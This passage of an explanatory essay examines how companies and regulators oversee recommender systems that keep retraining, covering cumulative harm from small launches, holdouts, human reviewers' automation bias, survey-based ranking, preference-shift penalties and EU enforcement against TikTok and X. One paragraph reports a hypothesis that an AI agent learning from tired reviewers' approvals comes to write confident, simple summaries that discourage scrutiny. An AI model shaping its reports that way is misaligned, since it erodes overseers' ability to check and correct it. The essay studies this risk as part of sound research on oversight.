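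Companies predict long-term results from short-term ones. Sigerson and colleagues describe how this can fail once people start to optimise the prediction. Suppose past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team that sends everyone a notification every seventh day will raise the first number, but there is no reason to expect the second to rise. This is the same problem as with watch time, but here it affects the evidence that reviewers use. Short tests also over-represent very active users and can leave out anyone who doesn't open the app during the test, including people the feed has already driven away.

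### A hundred launches that each look harmless

Small losses can pass every test and still add up. Suppose that 100 launches each lower some outcome, such as the share of users who are glad they opened the app, by 0.05%, and that each test can detect only changes above 0.1%. Every launch passes. Afterwards the outcome stands at

0.9995¹⁰⁰ = 0.951

of its original level, a fall of about 4.9% that no reviewer saw.

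Real tests don't have such a sharp cut-off, since chance makes some results look worse than they are. If 0.1% is the margin of error of a 95% confidence interval, about 16 of the 100 launches would show a significant fall and the company would stop them. Together, the other 84 would still lower the outcome by 4.1%.

*Neutral Is Not Free*, by Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes a common practice that makes this worse. It concerns "neutral" launches, such as software upgrades, which aim to save money or effort without affecting users. Most experimentation platforms pass these launches if the confidence interval for the effect contains zero. That rule treats a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. It also rewards poor tests, because a team that collects less data gets a wider interval, which is more likely to contain zero.

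They propose to calculate the expected loss instead:

expected loss = chance of harm × average size of the harm if there is any

Two launches with an estimated effect of zero, one with a standard error of 0.1% and the other with a standard error of 1%, would both pass the old rule. Their expected losses are 0.04% and 0.4%. Alcain and colleagues send a launch to human review at an expected loss of 0.3% and block it above 1%, so the launch with the noisier test now needs review. This means a team can no longer get a change through by testing it badly.

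The proposal improves each decision but doesn't by itself stop small losses from accumulating. A launch with an estimated loss of 0.05% and a margin of error of 0.1% has an expected loss of only about 0.054%, far too small to trigger a review. Meta tuned its limits to a noisier metric and could set lower ones for a precise metric, but any limit on single launches still allows many losses just below it.

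Adding up the estimates from past tests would help more. Over all 100 launches, the errors would mostly cancel out and the total would be about −5%, give or take 1%. The company already has this evidence but won't see it if every test has a separate report. But a total for only the 84 launches that passed would understate the loss. They passed partly because chance made them look good, so their estimates would add up to a loss of about 2.9% when the real one was 4.1%. Alcain and colleagues warn of this "winner's curse", which grows if teams keep trying new variants until one passes.

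A holdout avoids the problem because it measures the accumulated result directly. Suppose the company leaves a group of users out of all 100 launches, and the group is so small that a comparison can detect only differences of 1% or more. The gap would pass 1% after about 20 launches and reach 4.9% at the end. Staff couldn't tell from the gap which launch to reverse, and in this example no single launch is responsible.

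A holdout also becomes a less reliable comparison over time. If its model stops learning, its recommendations go stale, as with the Christmas recipes in January. For example, if staleness lowers the outcome in the holdout by 3%, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 4.9% to about 1.9%, and the new version looks much less harmful than it is. If the holdout's model keeps learning from everyone's data, it absorbs the influence that the holdout was meant to exclude. If it learns only from its own users, it has less data than the main model. The holdout also leaves out people who joined the platform later, unless the company keeps adding some of them.

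Running a holdout requires engineers to maintain old code and makes some users miss real improvements. Sigerson and colleagues say that companies therefore tend to reserve dedicated long-term holdouts for the changes with the greatest impact. LinkedIn's *SQR* (2018) observes that most run for a long time and then end "without any learning", and it advises teams to start one only with a clear objective. That is sensible for a single feature, but nobody would give any of the 100 small launches its own holdout, so only a holdout that covers the whole product would reveal their combined effect.

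### Harms that nobody measures

Longer tests and cleaner comparisons still cover only the outcomes a company records. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recommending With, Not For* that the designers of a recommender also choose how to evaluate it. Users take part mainly by clicking, watching or buying, and have little chance to object to anything those measures don't capture. Surveys cover a little more, but the designers write the questions.

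Recommender systems also affect people who don't use them. Ekstrand and colleagues include the subjects of recommended items, such as a community covered in a news story, among those with a stake in the system. If a feed spreads a false story about a shopkeeper who doesn't use the platform, the harm to the shopkeeper doesn't appear in either test group's results.

Uneven measurement can be as misleading as none. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a human rights review of Meta's effects in Israel and Palestine. Meta's software proactively detected potentially rule-breaking content in Arabic at a much higher rate than in Hebrew, probably because the company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. A guardrail based on those detections would have given a low count for Hebrew whatever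 people were posting, and anyone reading the dashboard could not have told whether the cause was missing software or civil conversation.

### Does a human reviewer add protection?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on a person to notice what the metrics leave out, and found that none had good evidence behind it. Some of these policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others stress human discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement.

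People trust algorithms too much in some cases and too little in others. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention and sometimes to harsher treatment of Black defendants. The usual remedies, explanations and training, did little to help, because explanations could increase people's trust even in wrong recommendations, and training did not remove automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite contrary evidence. Green also objects that a nominal overseer gives the public a false sense of security and takes the blame for managers' decisions.

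Green limits his criticism to people who review an algorithm's individual decisions as it makes them, such as a judge using a risk score. Someone who reviews a model launch has days to study evidence from many thousands of users, so Green's findings don't transfer directly. His remedy resembles a strict launch review, since an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

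More recent experiments suggest that automation bias is real but varies a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public. People abandoned their first answer for wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Reviewers who behaved like that would still catch many errors if they had formed their own view first.

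*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) tested whether professionals would filter out a bias they knew about. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a generic AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this advice might lead them to discriminate.

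Participants who were warned were no less likely to follow the advice than those with the fair AI. Participants who decided alone had slightly favoured women, but those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The oversight therefore failed, but not because people obeyed the AI. When the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. The advice shifted participants' choices, but they also overrode it to suit their own preferences.

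The experiment paid participants according to how well their chosen applicant performed, so it gave them no reward for fairness. In later interviews, 13 of them said that in their jobs they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of what was fair. This may be the most important finding for recommenders, because a reviewer at Facebook who understood the harm but whose job was to protect meaningful social interactions would have faced the same conflict. EU Policy Lab's summary of the research, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that organisations need to check the whole system and stop relying on individual overseers.

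Kennedy and colleagues apply such findings to recommender systems. They argue that people who check data or rate content can start a "cascade", in which several small errors combine into a large one. For example, a rater might misjudge a few videos. The model then learns from those ratings, and its recommendations look fine at first but get steadily worse. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. They also cite research by Gaudeul's team to say that human overseers were correct only about half the time. The nearest figure in that team's conference paper is the 55%, which measures how often people followed the AI, not how often they were right.

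Approving a long series of similar requests may also make people worse at the job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who stop doing a task lose the skill they need to judge it. They also hypothesize a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, and an AI agent that learns from those approvals starts to write confident, simple summaries that discourage scrutiny. Their evidence on lost skills comes largely from research on automation and on generative AI, including its use for writing essays, and only partly from programmers who supervise AI agents. An engineer who approves ideas from a system like AgentX is in a similar position to those programmers.

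### When an automatic guardrail does better

Companies can reply that software avoids most of these weaknesses. It doesn't get tired, applies the same limit to the hundredth launch as to the first, and can stop an experiment within minutes.

Meta's data on neutral launches give this reply some support. Alcain and colleagues compared their formula with an expert committee's decisions on 17 experiments. The committee had launched 14 and blocked three. With the limit set at 1%, the formula matched all 17 decisions. When they tested it on each decision using a limit set from the other 16, it matched all 14 launches and two of the three blocks. This suggests that a formula can reproduce most of a committee's decisions about a single metric. But the test included only three blocked launches, and it can't show that the committee was right because nobody knows the true effects.

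Automated checks can work without human review when the harm has a reliable metric, someone has deliberately chosen the limit for that metric, the effect appears during the test, the test and control groups don't affect each other, and the company can reverse the change. A fault that stops videos loading meets all these conditions. Waiting for a person to act would prolong the fault, and a person with the power to grant exceptions might let the change through.

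Consistency stops being an advantage if any of the conditions fails. A rule that can't detect a loss of 0.05% will miss it every time. An alarm may also leave people to find the cause, as when Facebook's engineers saw a surge in harmful posts and took five months to find the bug. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had noticed something that OpenAI had no metric for. That kind of judgement is the best reason to keep human reviewers, but only if they look at actual feeds, since reviewers who see only the dashboard miss the same problems as the software and work more slowly. They also need the power to block a launch.

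Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that would suit launch reviews. Software can do the routine checks beforehand, so that people can focus on questions of judgement. Reviewers can write down what they expect before they see the recommendation. The person who approves a change should not benefit from its approval, which conflicts with Booking.com's view that a change's owners judge its harm best. Companies can also plant known errors among the cases under review and count how many the reviewers catch. For a recommender, they could add a few launches with deliberately hidden faults to the queue, in a test environment where the faults could never reach users.

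## Can a recommender be designed to keep to goals that people set?

Monitoring detects drift only after it has begun. Engineers and researchers have also tried to build recommenders that are less likely to drift, most often by giving the system better evidence of what people want.

### Asking people about what they watch

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop where staff from five of seven platforms said they already surveyed users about individual posts, typically asking whether a post was worth the user's time. In 2020 Facebook began using predicted answers to that question as a factor in ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Platforms choose at random whom to survey, so a small, very active minority dominates the answers less than it dominates clicks.

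The main weakness of user surveys is that answers are rare. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of the time they are asked, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is at most one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches 400 videos a day would answer at most about once every 25 days.

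A model therefore has to predict nearly all the answers. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Meta's survey model for Reels predicts only whether a video matches a user's interests. Of the videos it classes as a match, 63.2% are, up from 48.3% under the old rules, and it finds 66.1% of all matches.

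Because survey answers are rare, they also have little effect on a model that learns from thousands of clicks for each answer. Li, He and colleagues therefore add a small set of weights that learn only from the survey. The main ranker can use the output of these weights but can't change them, and an extra training term pushes the ranker to place satisfying videos above disappointing ones. In a seven-day test on two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent.

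Kuaishou asks only people who have watched a video for at least seven seconds or reached its halfway point, so it gets no answers from people who swipe away at once. The question also covers only one video at a time. Someone who enjoyed every video but regretted spending the evening watching them would still answer "satisfied" each time, and training on those answers would lead to more such evenings.

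Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, try to learn more from behaviour without extra surveys. Their model, also at Kuaishou, predicts both a score for each video and an uncertainty, which is high when the signals conflict, for example when people tend to click on a video but leave early. Each pair of videos then counts in training with the weight

ω = γ·(U − U_min)/(U_max − U_min)

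Here U is the pair's combined uncertainty, U_min and U_max are the lowest and highest values in the batch, and γ is a scaling factor. Shao and colleagues report closer agreement with questionnaire answers, and Kuaishou has adopted the method. But the formula gives the pair with the least conflict a weight of zero. If an enraging video gets more clicks, comments and watch time than a calm one, the signals all favor the enraging video, so the method detects no conflict.

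The choice of survey question matters as much as the modelling. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey at Meta in which users rated how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Their answers predicted next-day visits better than clicks or answers about interest or time well spent did. Using the answers in ranking raised retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day test. Although this feedback comes explicitly from users, it measures the company's goal of getting them to return. A person who wants to stop watching gossip videos but can't might truthfully answer "very likely".

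Companies also choose how to word their survey questions. Participants at the 2024 paper's workshop had found that people often give different answers when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. An overseer would therefore want to know which questions the company tried and dropped.

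Quality ratings avoid part of this problem because paid raters, or models trained on their judgements, score a post regardless of who is viewing it. They can also benefit the company commercially, as the long tests at Facebook and YouTube showed. But they replace the user's opinion with whatever standards the company gives its raters.

### Penalising changes in what people want

Even a perfect survey can't show whether the feed has changed the person who answers it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating such changes before a company deploys a new recommender. The researchers train a model on records of what earlier systems offered people and what they chose. They then use the model to simulate how tastes would develop under the new system, and compare the result with "safe shifts", meaning changes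 people have some reason to trust.

They measure the distance from a safe shift by asking how much more the chosen items are worth to the changed user than to the same user after the safe shift:

D = sum over time of (x·u_now − x·u_safe)

Here x describes an item, u describes a person's tastes, and x·u is the item's value to someone with those tastes. One candidate for u_safe is the user's starting tastes. The other is the tastes the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The system then learns to maximise the total of

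x·u_now + ν₁·(x·u_start) + ν₂·(x·u_random)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two safe shifts count. Let both be 1. An item worth 0.9 by present tastes, 0.1 by starting tastes and 0.2 by the tastes of the random feed scores 1.2. An item worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 1.7. An ordinary system would prefer the first item and the penalised system the second. (The numbers are invented.)

The table shows results for simulated users, with the total value of the recommendations judged by each set of tastes.

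| Tastes used to judge | No penalty, next step only | No penalty, long-term planning | Penalty, long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the system that planned ahead did best when judged by its users' present tastes, but worse than nothing when judged by the tastes they had started with. The penalty prevented this but reduced the value measured by present tastes by about 30%, which a company would see as lost engagement.

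These results assume perfect knowledge of how tastes change. When the researchers used the learned model for both training and evaluation, the penalised system still scored higher. But the estimate of the unpenalised system's combined score, the sum of the three values, was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company that approved any system scoring above 5 would have accepted it. The researchers also built the simulation so that a long-term planner would gain by changing tastes, and they don't claim the results would apply to real users.

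### Influence compared with what?

Both safe shifts are open to objection. A feed that holds people to their starting tastes could never help a beginner learn to like jazz. A random feed can also change people's tastes, and few people have used one, so a company would have little data on its effects.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty is more fundamental than these two choices. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 points by his present tastes but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one he sees after that scores +100 by his new tastes. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions at each moment does best by converting him.

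Before his conversion, Bob would want the system never to do this, but afterward he would want it always to. No policy is best for both Bobs, and which one should count can't be determined from the numbers. The numbers could be exactly the same for a man who dislikes opera until a few good recordings win him over, a change most people would welcome.

The 2024 paper compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. Each has a serious weakness.

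| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | The system can gain by changing them |
| Those the user ends up with | Any change that leaves the user content counts as success |
| Those the user started with | The system may hold the user to them |
| Those the user would have had without the system | The system can't help the user to improve on them |
| Present ones, with all influence forbidden | The system may be able to do very little |
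| Present ones, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait can still pay |
| One set judged to be correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible set, none left worse off than without the system | Sometimes only doing nothing qualifies |

Regular retraining doesn't solve the problem. If the company surveys Bob again after the change, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new data will support what the system is already doing.

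The estimates may still be useful as a warning. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggest that a large departure from the safe shifts should prompt further investigation, and a debatable baseline is good enough for that. Using the baseline as an objective is riskier, because the system would optimise for somebody's disputed idea of natural tastes. In either case, people should choose the baseline before they see which recommender it favours.

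### Correcting what the system learns from itself

Other remedies correct the bias that arises when a system learns from its own choices, without addressing users' tastes. For example, dividing each video's clicks by the number of times it was shown removes the error that caused the runaway feed of A and B videos described earlier.

The correction is noisy for anything the system seldom shows. Suppose the user clicks on 55% of A videos and 50% of B videos, and the feed shows only 100 of type B. Chance will often add or remove five clicks on B, which shifts its estimated click rate by five percentage points, as much as the gap between the types. If the system never shows B, it has no data on B to correct. Showing some videos at random supplies the missing data, but people then see some videos that the system predicts they will like less.

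A single correction may also wear off. In the runaway feed, A's share rose from 50% to 72% in ten updates. If staff reset it to 50% and changed nothing else, it would return to 72% after another ten. De Pasquale and colleagues give this kind of reason for treating a recommender as a control system, which, like a thermostat, keeps measuring its output and adjusting to it. If a controller moved A's share halfway back to 50% after each update, the share would settle at about 52%.

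De Pasquale and colleagues propose adding such a target to the objective as a penalty over time instead of enforcing it on every recommendation. They argue that balance over a longer period can help a platform by keeping creators and users from leaving. However, a controller needs measurements soon after it acts. It could hold the mix of topics steady, but it would react late to regrets that users report two weeks afterwards. Designers must also decide whether 50% is the right share.

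Researchers have tested few such methods under realistic conditions. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy for bias with repeated retraining or on live users. Fourteen used only simulations, seven only A/B tests, and three both. Many of the 347 papers had nothing to do with feedback loops, so a survey of popularity bias that the review cites may better show how rare such tests are. In that survey, 115 of 127 studies used stored data and never updated the model.

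Of the 24 papers, 13 measured only performance, such as click rates, which can't show whether the bias fell. The review also cites simulations in which a remedy worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining. A live A/B test might miss such a failure if it ended too early or if data from both groups trained the same model.

### Favouring posts that both sides approve of

Designers can also give the ranking a different goal. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people from opposing groups approve of. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like one post, while 40% of each party like another. The first post ranks higher by average approval, 45% to 40%, but it falls behind the second, 10% to 40%, if the system scores each post by its approval in the party that likes it less.

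Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this idea and several related ones on 9,386 US users over six months around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Each person had either an ordinary feed or one of five alternatives:

- **Uprank Bridging** raised posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning.
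- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also lowered insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that contradict common ideas about each party.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced them with posts that a language model expected average Democrats and Republicans to value.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Taken together, the five rankers reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

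The fall in hostility is small and significant only at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time even if the rankers had no effect. Still, hostility fell under all five rankers, and the effect is close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found on X.

The evidence for bridging itself is weaker. Diverse Approval, the ranker that followed the idea most directly, had no statistically significant effect on hostility. Two other rankers did have one, but one of them also demoted outrage and the other added news. The differences between rankers may be due to chance, but present evidence supports demoting outrage more than it supports rewarding agreement alone.

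Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. So a less hostile feed does not necessarily reduce the time users spend on a platform, at least where the existing ranking is far from the one that maximizes engagement.

The extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't show how creators would respond. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopts such a ranking, because creators would have a reason to be constructive. But creators could learn to imitate whatever the classifiers score highly, much as publishers learned to provoke comments on Facebook. Ranking by shared approval could also bury a true report of mistreatment that only the affected group wants to see.

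### Buttons, sliders and prompts

A platform can let users adjust their feeds themselves instead of inferring a goal for them. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with data from volunteers and found that even the most effective button prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations. Meta introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons on Facebook the same year, noting that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer similar ones. It added a "Not Interested" button to Reels in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

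At most platforms in the survey by Cunningham and colleagues, only a few percent of users used such controls, not counting the choice of whom to follow. Defaults have far more effect. An internal Meta document from 2021 recorded that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A company can therefore offer a control and be fairly sure that it will change little.

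Even so, the few people who press the buttons provide useful evidence about everyone's feed. Facebook trained a model to predict when users would dismiss a post and used its predictions in ranking posts. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%.

Language models now let users make more detailed requests. Roboin describes a prototype that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, showed in June 2026. A user types something like "More funny content, less politics", and Grok turns the request into sliders for topics such as science, gaming and sports. X already offers Custom Timelines and a Snooze Topics setting that hides chosen topics for 24 hours. Bier said these features help power users.

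Bier said that X had built many versions of sliders and prompts but was still unsure whether people could express what they want through toggles, or whether X could turn those wishes into a feed. X would also have to decide whether someone who had opted out of news should still see posts about an earthquake or a terrorist attack.

His first doubt may be too pessimistic about motivated users. In *Alexandria* (2025), participants could raise or lower posts according to the values the posts expressed, and when the full library of values was available, they used about 49% of it on average. Most everyday users would probably make less effort than people in a study. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) had 141 people compare X's own ranking with one based on a value important to them and judge which feed contained more of that value. This tested whether people could see the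 difference, but not whether they would be happier with the new feed after several months.

Topic sliders also control only part of the objective. A user who sets sport to 20% decides how much sport appears, but the model still chooses which sports videos to show and may favor ones that start arguments. Retraining can make these choices worse while the slider stays at 20%. User controls can help people correct their own feeds, but they don't give anyone oversight of the model that everyone shares.

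### Who chooses the goal?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives an example of a conflict that better design can't resolve. Its Add News ranker reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations but lowered users' ratings of their recent experiences on social media by 0.068. Even if everyone read these results correctly, a public body worried about political hostility might adopt the ranker, users might reject it, and a company might care most about how many minutes of use it gained or lost.

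Companies currently set the goals of their recommenders. Young US adults who took part in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought that engagement metrics persist because they suit platforms' incentives, not because they reflect users' values. The study recommends using stated preferences alongside engagement. That would give users more influence, but users disagree with one another. For example, participants in *Alexandria* often chose to see less of the value "collectivism", which other people consider a virtue.

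Ekstrand and colleagues argue that users, creators and others affected by a recommender should help set its goals and design its evaluation, as full partners of the engineers. Their model is participatory design, which grew out of the Scandinavian labour movement and gave workers a say in new workplace technology. Those workers had trade unions to bargain for them, whereas users of a feed mostly have no such organisation, and volunteers at a design workshop may not be representative of the millions of other users. Participation could still produce a better-informed goal than engineers would choose alone, but the company could ignore that goal unless someone had the power to enforce it.

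## Can regulators, courts and auditors oversee a system that keeps changing?

Unlike users, governments can order a company to change its feed, make it open its records, or fine it. But the law works mostly through reports and decisions that describe a system at one point in time. A model that receives new weights every ten minutes is updated 52,560 times between annual reports.

Because a feed keeps changing between inspections, annual inspection can work only if reviewers examine something that lasts longer than one version, such as the company's procedure for making updates or the feed's measured effects on people.

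### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

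The full text published by the Council of the EU lists the risks, which include harm to minors, elections, public health and people's mental well-being. A platform must consider how its recommender's design influences these risks, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include testing and adapting the recommender.

Once a year, an independent firm audits the platform's compliance at the platform's expense. The firm may not have sold the platform other related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give it data, access to premises and answers to its questions. The firm's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the platform has a month to adopt a plan in response. The auditor can't order changes to a feed, and the platform may decline a recommendation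 if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures.

Users get some information and a way to opt out. Under Article 27, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders and why some matter more than others. This explanation can miss an important change. In the earlier example, cutting the "see less" weight from 10 to 2 put the prank video ahead of the bicycle video, but a list of parameters without their weights could have stayed the same.

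Article 38 requires each recommender to have at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi (2026) complained that YouTube had made this option counter-intuitive and difficult to reach. Very few people change a default, so it matters a good deal where the switch is placed. Even a prominent switch only lets people leave the personalised feed, not control how it develops.

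Article 40 comes closer to what oversight of updates would need. It lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tests it, as the law firm Freshfields notes, and lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks. Researchers could ask for dated records of what comparable users saw, which would help distinguish gradual drift from the effects of a sudden release. But their right covers only data, so they can't use it to keep a group of users on an old model. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving researchers insufficient data, according to IT-Online.

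### Does a routine update trigger a review?

The duty to assess risks in advance probably doesn't cover a new set of weights, because it applies to "functionalities" and new weights add no function. A new reward might count if its likely effects were serious enough, but the platform is the first to judge that. Like a single A/B test, the duty can also miss harm that builds up over many launches. If 100 launches each do slight harm, none of them is likely to have the "critical impact" that triggers an assessment, even if the total harm is large.

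The Commission's best-known cases under this duty both concern new features. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, and it threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them two days later. On 5 August it made binding commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, according to the Commission's list of cases.

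The case shows that the advance duty can work quickly. However, the rewards were a named feature with a launch date, and TikTok could remove them without changing its ranking model. If retraining had made the ordinary feed equally hard to stop using, officials would have had no launch to notice.

The second case concerns the Grok chatbot on X, which users could ask to alter photographs of real people, including children. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had sent the required risk assessment before adding Grok's functions. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included it because it is either part of X's service or a related system.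 Grok is a chatbot, not a ranking system, but the same problem could arise with a feed if a company decides for itself which systems to include in its report.

On 26 January 2026, the day it opened the Grok inquiry, the Commission also extended its older investigation of X's recommender to cover the switch to a Grok-based system. According to Musk, the feed had been "purely AI" since November. The review therefore began about two months after the change, and it began because officials chose to investigate.

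The Commission had prepared for such a change a year earlier. In January 2025 it took three technical steps to investigate X's recommender, EUbusiness reported. One was an order to preserve internal documents about future changes to the recommender, originally until the end of that year. Such an order doesn't delay updates, but X's rewrite fell within the period it covered, so investigators should be able to find out who decided what.

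### Slow cases and a moving feed

The main DSA cases about feeds stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Case | Opened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's rewards | 22 April 2024 | Closed by binding commitments on 5 August 2024 |
| TikTok's addictive design | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings on 6 February 2026; no final decision |
| TikTok's "rabbit holes" | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings on 6 November 2026; no final decision |
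| X's recommender | 18 December 2023 | Extended in January 2026; no findings on the recommender |

The February findings against TikTok dealt with features such as infinite scroll, which the Commission thinks can put people into "autopilot mode". A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The November findings are about the feedback loop itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, which can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials believe no regulator had previously taken such a step against a large platform's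 engagement-based recommender. The officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they were concerned about the effect of hundreds of similar videos in a row.

Investigators used internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official told Martin that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm."

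TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. The audit by Pecher and colleagues found that TikTok steered its test accounts away from vaccine and climate videos. The Commission looked at different topics, so the two results are compatible, and they suggest that repetition varies a lot by topic.

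The November findings came 991 days after the case opened. If TikTok updated its shared network once a day, as ByteDance's Monolith did in 2022, the network went through nearly a thousand versions in that time. The company can therefore reply that investigators tested a system it no longer runs. X's case is more extreme because the company replaced most of its recommender during the investigation.

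If the Commission ordered TikTok to limit an outcome, such as by keeping repeated exposure to certain themes below a stated level, the order would apply to every later version of the system. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) describes remedies that concern the inputs instead. Regulators want TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make user controls easier to reach.

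This would give the company less say over the system's objective. It would not guarantee less repetition, because someone who is unhappy about their body may explicitly ask for dieting videos. A draft EU law, the KIDS Act, has a similar weakness. It would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children, but its literal wording might permit a formula with 99% of its weight on watch time and 1% on survey answers.

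### Risk reports without a measure of drift

TikTok had already acknowledged in its 2025 risk report that repeated viewing of certain material could harm people even if every video followed its rules. But it did not rate repetition separately, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). It rated a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes overuse and dangerous challenges, as medium-high risk before safeguards and medium afterwards.

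TikTok supported the lower rating partly with counts of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion, spaces out videos that break no rule, so removal counts can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. Auditors also have no fixed standard for checking repetition because, as Isola points out, TikTok doesn't specify how much it allows and says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

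A more useful report would include a simple measure for each month of the year, such as the share of teenagers who received more than ten videos about weight loss in a day. Readers could then see any gradual rise, and the auditor could recalculate a few months' figures from TikTok's logs.

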